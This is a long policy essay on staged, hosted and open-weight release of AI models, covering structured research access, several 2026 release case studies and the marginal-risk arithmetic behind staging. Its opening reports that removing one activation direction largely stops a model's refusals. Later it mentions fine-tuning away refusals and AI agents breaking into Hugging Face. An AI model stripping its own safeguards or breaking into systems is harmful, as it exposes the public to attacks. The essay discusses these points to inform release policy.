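Open weights have still led to useful discoveries. Researchers found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its activations, and that removing this direction largely stops the model from refusing. Thinking Machines says researchers could learn how shallow such safeguards are only because they had open weights. A host could have allowed the same experiment, but researchers would have had to request the right kind of access before knowing what they would find.

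### Working on the host's computers

The widest access short of handing over the weights lets researchers run their own code on machines the host controls, remotely or on site. They can use almost any method, including changing the weights, while the host tries to stop them from copying the files. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a visitor opens, and escorts in sensitive rooms.

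Another possibility is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run an evaluator's program while keeping the model and test data private. An enclave might also let an evaluator keep an attack secret from the host. But Charnock and colleagues consider such tools too inefficient for routine use on large models, and current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

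Supervision takes up staff time, which gives developers a reason to keep visits short. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or repeat those that fail. Someone who received OPT-175B's weights in May 2022 could still have been experimenting with them seven months later.

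Few outsiders get the deeper forms of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often have only an API and depend on the developer's discretion. Its examples of deeper access include tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by US and British government institutes, and pilots by the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. A university group without such a relationship may get no more access than a paying customer. Some of the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access.

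### Who controls access

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies power over who may use and study their models. Shevlane replies that open weights let people use a model as they like but give them no say in how others use it. He thinks society can gain that say only through institutions, such as a government that sets rules for access or requires companies to admit outside researchers.

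That is a fair point about collective control, but it does little to help a researcher whom the company has turned down, and who wouldn't have had to ask if the weights were open. Mozilla recommends that policymakers create an independently run access programme, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow.

Hosting also requires money and staff that a small developer may not have. Shevlane proposes a shared platform, comparable to Hugging Face, that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who gets what kind of access. AI Sweden could have used such a platform for GPT-SW3, but the many users who wanted to run the model on their own machines would still have needed the weights.

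### Why OpenAI moved to hosted access

In a comment to NTIA describing its move from GPT-2 to GPT-3, OpenAI (2024) wrote that seeing no significant misuse of the smaller GPT-2 models had given it the confidence to release the full model's weights. This account is simpler than OpenAI's 2019 explanation, which relied heavily on the full model being only slightly more convincing than the previous one.

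In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, which was much more capable than GPT-2, through an API. The company wanted the model to earn money for its research. It also thought hosting was safer, because it could not predict every use and could not restrict an open model that turned out to be harmful. According to Shevlane, OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 by risk. It generally considered extracting keywords safe, banned spam, and decided case by case on tools that write social media posts.

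Hosting later helped OpenAI find misuse that it could not have seen with GPT-2. It worked with Microsoft to detect state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, study their activity and disrupt their operations. OpenAI argues that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting the company.

This is much better evidence about advanced attackers than OpenAI got from searching forums for misuse of GPT-2, but it covers only the groups OpenAI noticed. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in defending hosted access when it gave this account to a government agency considering policy on open weights.

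### The Thinking Machines proposal

OpenAI used hosting as an alternative to publishing GPT-3's weights. In 2026, Thinking Machines proposed using it as a route to publication. Its plan has four kinds of hosted access before open weights:

1. Defenders get limited access, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems.
2. Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build better protection.
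3. Vetted safety researchers can examine and modify its internals.
4. The public can use it under monitoring, so that the company can look for patterns of misuse.

At each stage, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option the evidence supports, so the sequence isn't fixed and doesn't have to end with publication. A model that is too dangerous to open today might become safe enough once defenders have repaired the software it could attack. The company also wants the stages to move quickly, because defenders learn little of lasting value from a model that attackers can soon surpass.

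The plan makes good use of each group, but when Thinking Machines proposed it, the company had not yet decided what evidence would justify the next stage, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It promised to publish evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions later.

The company's own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, were an easy test of the idea, because it saw little added risk in opening them. The company also runs Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service, so it has a business interest in favoring that stage.

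### Mythos and Astra

Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles the beginning of this plan. In April 2026, the company gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences before the model reached the public. Thinking Machines compares this to privately telling a software company about a flaw so that the company can fix it before attackers hear about it.

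RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes this kind of access from access for governments and for independent evaluators, who test whether the model itself is safe. A bank that uses Mythos to search its own software may find a hundred flaws. The search also shows what the model can do, but it provides very little evidence about how many criminals would use the model.

The outsiders who got into Mythos never had its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access, which Meta could not do after LLaMA's weights leaked.

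OpenAI limited abilities as well as users when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later, it began giving selected organisations a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company plans to expand access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. A developer can therefore release one model's abilities in steps, somewhat as OpenAI released GPT-2 in growing sizes, but here it can reverse each step.

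### Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered access to Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, through its API before releasing the weights. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

In the meantime, according to Alliancy's *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*, Mistral wanted to study the model's abilities and behaviour in realistic conditions with developers, security specialists and public authorities. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* adds that security experts and authorities would test a version with fewer restrictions. That was sensible, since people who download the weights can also remove restrictions.

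It is unclear what could have stopped the release. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, but did not say the model had to pass them. Mistral gave the release date at the start, and none of the news reports mentions a result that would have cancelled it.

The tests seem to have changed the model. According to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Mistral said that testing with governments and companies had helped it improve the released version. It also conceded that the model could make real attacks easier, and said it had adjusted the safeguards. By Mistral's own measurements, the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, though fine-tuning could lower that rate.

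The early users tested a version of the model that was not quite final, as Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* pointed out. Mistral was still training it during the preview by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Charnock and colleagues warn of this problem in long evaluations, but here it arose in a preview of only 17 working days. If the training made the model better at hacking in the last week, a test from the first week could have understated the released model's risk.

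Mistral has kept a specialised variant for selected partners. It has wider abilities for tasks such as testing whether attackers can break into a system. According to Arab48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026), partners must pass checks, sign contracts and test only systems they own or have permission to examine. Mistral can't apply those checks to the public version. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that once a model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access".

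### What monitored public use adds

A developer that lets the public use its full hosted model sees what ordinary people ask that model to do, which neither staging by size nor staging by audience shows. A popular service can also attract far more users than any research stage, and the host can count attempted misuse rather than wait for reports.

People use the hosted model under safeguards that disappear once the weights are public. Mistral reported that its new model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a test of hacking skills, while GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because it refused parts of the task. Mistral had an obvious interest in that comparison, but a low score caused by refusals is almost no evidence of what people could do with a model once they removed those refusals.

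A developer can partly correct for this by counting attempts. In an invented example, 40 in every 100,000 users try to run a scam with the hosted model. Vetted testers find that 20% of such attempts would succeed without safeguards, so 8 of the 40 users would succeed. If safeguards stop 6 of those 8, the developer sees only 2 successes, a quarter of the number to expect after full release. Multiplying the 40 attempts by the testers' 20% success rate would give the correct number.

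That is still too low if some people avoid the hosted model because they know the provider is watching, since the provider can't count people who never open an account. If another 40 scammers per 100,000 people wait for the weights, the true number is 16. Some attempts will also look innocent, and a scammer who gets one refusal may leave without revealing the rest of the plan.

Testing a hosted version also doesn't reveal misuse that depends on tools developed later, such as the method for adapting Stable Diffusion to particular faces with little compute. A developer that offered hosted fine-tuning might see early signs of such misuse, but only for the training methods it supports.

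A host could loosen its safeguards gradually and tighten them again if misuse rises. This would bring the test closer to the conditions after release, but it would also allow some of the harm the stage is meant to prevent. Even with every filter off, users would know that the host could see their requests, which it could no longer do once they downloaded the weights.

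## When does staging by audience, by size or by both make sense?

The best design depends on the harm a developer fears. Staging by audience suits harms that a few capable people could cause. For example, if a model can write working attack software, a single criminal group could use it to shut down hospitals. The developer then mainly needs to know what the model can do, and vetted experts can find that out with the full model.

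Other harms depend on how many people try to cause them. Many image generators, for example, can put a classmate's face on a naked body. Vetted researchers can't tell a developer how many people will do this, but public use of a smaller version may give some idea. Staging by size therefore suits this kind of harm, provided the smaller version can already cause a weaker form of it.

Size is a poor guide to ability when the gains come from further training. According to Z.AI's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Its score for exploiting software flaws still more than doubled. Staging the release by parameter count would have given Z.AI no smaller step to learn from, but the company could have published copies saved partway through the further training.

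Each tester who receives the weights could leak them, so the risk grows with the number of testers. Giving the files to twenty specialists carries little risk, but a study that needs a thousand people is safer if the weights stay on the developer's own computers.

Early access is more valuable if defenders can use it to fix something. Anthropic gave Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with it, compared with 22 fixes in Firefox 148 from an earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6. The stronger model accounts for only part of the increase, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its engineers had also become much better at using such models. Potential victims of harms like sexual deepfakes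 can't make an equivalent repair in advance.

A developer can also combine the two designs by giving the public a weaker version while experts test the full one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This makes sense if the harm requires both a capable model and many willing users. Combining them takes more time and staff, so the developer should include each part only if its results could change the release decision.

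### How long a stage can protect the public

Staging a release has little value if the release adds little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people can already cause. For an open release, the most important comparison is with the best existing open model. Closed models may be stronger, but their hosts can monitor and restrict them.

GLM-5.3 shows how marginal risk can differ between two related abilities. In Z.AI's tests, it scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 80.0. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model exploits vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Kimi K3 scored 32.2. Holding back GLM-5.3 therefore denied attackers little extra ability to find flaws, but a good deal of extra ability to exploit them. Z.AI had an interest in these results, though CAISI,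 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also measured 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench.

The comparison should account for the hardware people have. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open model for a single server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup for it uses at least 64 processors. A new model that runs on one processor could therefore add risk even if it is weaker than Kimi K3.

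Marginal risk also changes as other developers publish their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag rose to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score.

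The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Companies with leading closed models also don't always release their best models.

Others have measured the lag in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking, while CAISI (2026) assessed general ability. Mozilla estimated the length of the tasks models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models on a fixed index, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists Epoch's own newer estimate for hacking.

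| Who measured it | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best one on each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | The general trend | 4.4 months |
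| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Most leading models, on release | 2 to 6 months |

Some of the variation comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka measures it on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the closed model it matched. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's average includes these periods of waiting for a better open model.

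The choice of closed model to compare against can matter even more. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, while TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported that it took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

A developer whose model equals the best closed ones can use these figures to estimate how long it has before another open model catches up. If its model is only slightly better than the best open one, it may have just a few weeks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model when it came out on 16 June 2026. Kimi K3 was ahead of it in hacking by about the end of July, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which scored higher still, on 28 August.

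A simple calculation shows why a long stage adds little protection. Suppose rivals publish equivalent models at a constant average rate, with an average wait of L months. A stage planned to last T months then protects the public for an average of:

L × (1 − e^(−T/L))

With L at four months, a two-month stage gives 1.6 months of protection on average, a six-month stage gives 3.1, and a one-year stage gives only 3.8. These figures assume that rivals appear at a constant rate, which real rivals don't, and a developer that knows one is about to publish should use that information instead.

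A leak can also end the protection. At the illustrative leak rate used earlier, the first leak among 1,000 recipients would come after ten weeks on average. Given the four-month average wait for a rival as well, the protection from a stage with no planned end would last about six weeks on average with 1,000 recipients and about 15 weeks with 100.

### An image generator whose harm comes from mass use

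Suppose a company has built an image generator that can learn a person's face from five photographs, while existing open generators need about 20. The company has also trained a small version that needs 20. It mainly fears that many people will make sexual pictures of women they know.

The company should stage this release by size, after a few weeks of expert testing. People who support victims could suggest what to test, and a few technical testers could measure how much easier the full version makes it to copy a face. A longer research stage wouldn't reveal how many people would misuse the generator, just as Stable Diffusion's research stage didn't reveal how many deepfake variants the public would make.

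The company should then publish the small version, which adds little ability because people can already get generators that need 20 photographs. For two or three months, it should count new deepfake variants of every generator on public sharing sites, since some people will just switch to the new one. If 300 variants of the new generator appear and the monthly total across all generators stays near 1,000, most of those 300 probably replaced others. If the total rises to 1,300, the release may well have added harm, and the company should hold back the full version.

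This count excludes private use, and interest in a small version may be lower than interest in the better one. The count is still useful because people share these variants openly, which they don't do with phishing tools.

If an open generator that needs only five photographs already exists, the company gains little by staging and should publish the full version after testing it. If the small version can't learn faces, the company should instead offer monitored fine-tuning on its own computers. If legally authorised testers find that either version readily makes child sexual abuse images, the company shouldn't publish that version unless it can reliably remove the ability, which takes more than an optional filter.

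### A language model with strong hacking ability

Suppose a language model matches the best closed models at breaking into computers and is far ahead of any open model, but its small version can't write working attacks. Publishing the small version first would therefore be safe but would reveal very little about the full model.

The developer should stage this release by audience and start with hosted access for defenders. About three months of this access would be a reasonable first plan, because defenders need time to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. Some users are slow to update, so Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix.

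A fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which may be enough time for an evaluation but is short for getting repairs onto people's computers.

Defenders may have had a head start on GLM-5.3 anyway. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, beat it on ExploitBench. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders with access to the closed ones. The lag doesn't help all defenders equally. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leading US models refused to help the company investigate, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

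People disagree about how much an open hacking model adds to real attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in this argument, and according to the article, early tests of other open models suggested that the alarm might be excessive. But Axios reported that researchers at Dream found someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

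The developer should decide before the stage begins what would stop the release. It could use a test like AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The developer might withhold the weights if a copy without safety training completes the whole attack in more than one of ten attempts. Passing this threshold would justify more caution, but it wouldn't prove that the model can defeat a well-guarded company, because the simulation has no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms.

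If a rival publishes an equivalent open model, the developer should usually end the stage, because further delay mainly deprives defenders of an alternative to the rival's model. If no rival has done so and many serious flaws remain unfixed after three months, the developer should extend the stage. It could also avoid much of the problem by leaving hacking tasks out of the model's training. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 on such tasks, and Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities appear only with specific training. But a model without that training would be less useful for finding flaws.

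### A biology model with few expert users

Finally, suppose a model helps biologists plan experiments on viruses, and about 3,000 laboratories have a serious use for it. Very few people have both the skill and the desire to make a weapon with it, but one successful attempt could be catastrophic. No realistic number of harmless downloads could rule out a risk that rare. Early access also helps defenders less than it does in software, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a browser.

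The developer should combine the two designs here, although the public version should differ from the complete one in training data rather than size. The developer could train the public version without the most dangerous biological documents and publish it after testing. A small group of vetted biologists would use the complete version on the developer's computers, and the developer would not promise a date for publishing that version's weights. Most serious users belong to identifiable institutions, so they are easier to vet than the users of an image generator.

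Thinking Machines says filtering might work better in biology than in other fields because much of the knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns these from particular documents. Early studies found that removing such documents lowered scores on tests of dangerous ability without harming unrelated skills. A strong model might still work out the missing knowledge by reasoning, and an attacker could try to restore it by fine-tuning. The testers should test for both before the developer publishes the filtered version.

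The four-month lag for general models is weak evidence of how soon rivals would build an equivalent biology model. OpenFold3 followed AlphaFold 3's weights by eleven months, but that is only one case. Restrictions can also speed up replication, as they did with OpenFold, so the developer should give access to companies and less well-known institutions where it can.

The developer could publish the complete version if experts found that it gave a skilled biologist no more dangerous help than existing open tools. Withholding it would also protect little if someone else published an equivalent model. But if the testers could easily restore the missing knowledge to the filtered version, the developer should withhold that version too.

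### Whether staging is worth the delay

Some people think staging does more harm than good. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should judge open models by their marginal risk, and found too little research to establish how large that risk was. AI Sweden worried that a few companies would control the technology. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue defends openness on security grounds, arguing in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

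Delay also favours established institutions, which are the easiest to vet. Safety isn't always the real reason for the delay. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that gaps between announcing a model and publishing its weights were growing, and that the reasons were shifting from safety reviews to business. Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's. It never published the weights of Behemoth, a later model.

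The best reply is that marginal reasoning applies to benefits too. If existing open models are nearly as good, people lose little by waiting a few weeks for a new one. If the new model is much better, they lose more, but the possible harm is also greater and nobody can recall the weights. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, also thinks Delangue overstates the case for open defence. He argues that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

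Others want a developer to demonstrate safety before it publishes the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several tiers of access and would open a model only when credible evidence shows that people can manage its risks. They don't regard the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as proof of safety. People who hold this view can still value openness. Elizabeth Seger, who led a 2023 paper arguing that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to open, at least at first, also told TIME that open communities bring a wider and more diverse group of people into AI development.

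The main difficulty with this position is that nobody has agreed on what counts as demonstrated safety. A developer can show that testers failed to find a dangerous ability, but not that millions of users will fail too. Expensive tests would also favour large companies. Özcan and colleagues themselves observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous, so a cautious developer may lose out while the public gets an equivalent model anyway.

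They want independent evaluators to define the standards and governments to enforce them. That would answer the objection only if the rules covered most developers of strong open models, including those in China. There is a little evidence that voluntary caution can spread. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Z.AI was, to his knowledge, the first Chinese company to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

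A third view is that a stage is worthless unless the developer could still decide not to publish. If a developer sets a release date that no finding could change, the tests can't prevent a bad release. Neither Z.AI, for GLM-5.3, nor Mistral, for Large 4, seems to have named a test result that would make it cancel publication.

But a stage with a fixed end date can be useful for preparation. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws even when the release is certain, and testers' findings may lead the developer to improve the model. A known date also helps defenders plan and gives recipients less reason to leak the weights. These benefits justify some delay, even though the stage isn't a real test of whether to publish.

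A developer that wants both could announce a provisional release date and the test results that would postpone or cancel the release. Outside testers would need permission to publish those results, since otherwise the developer could quietly ignore its own limits.
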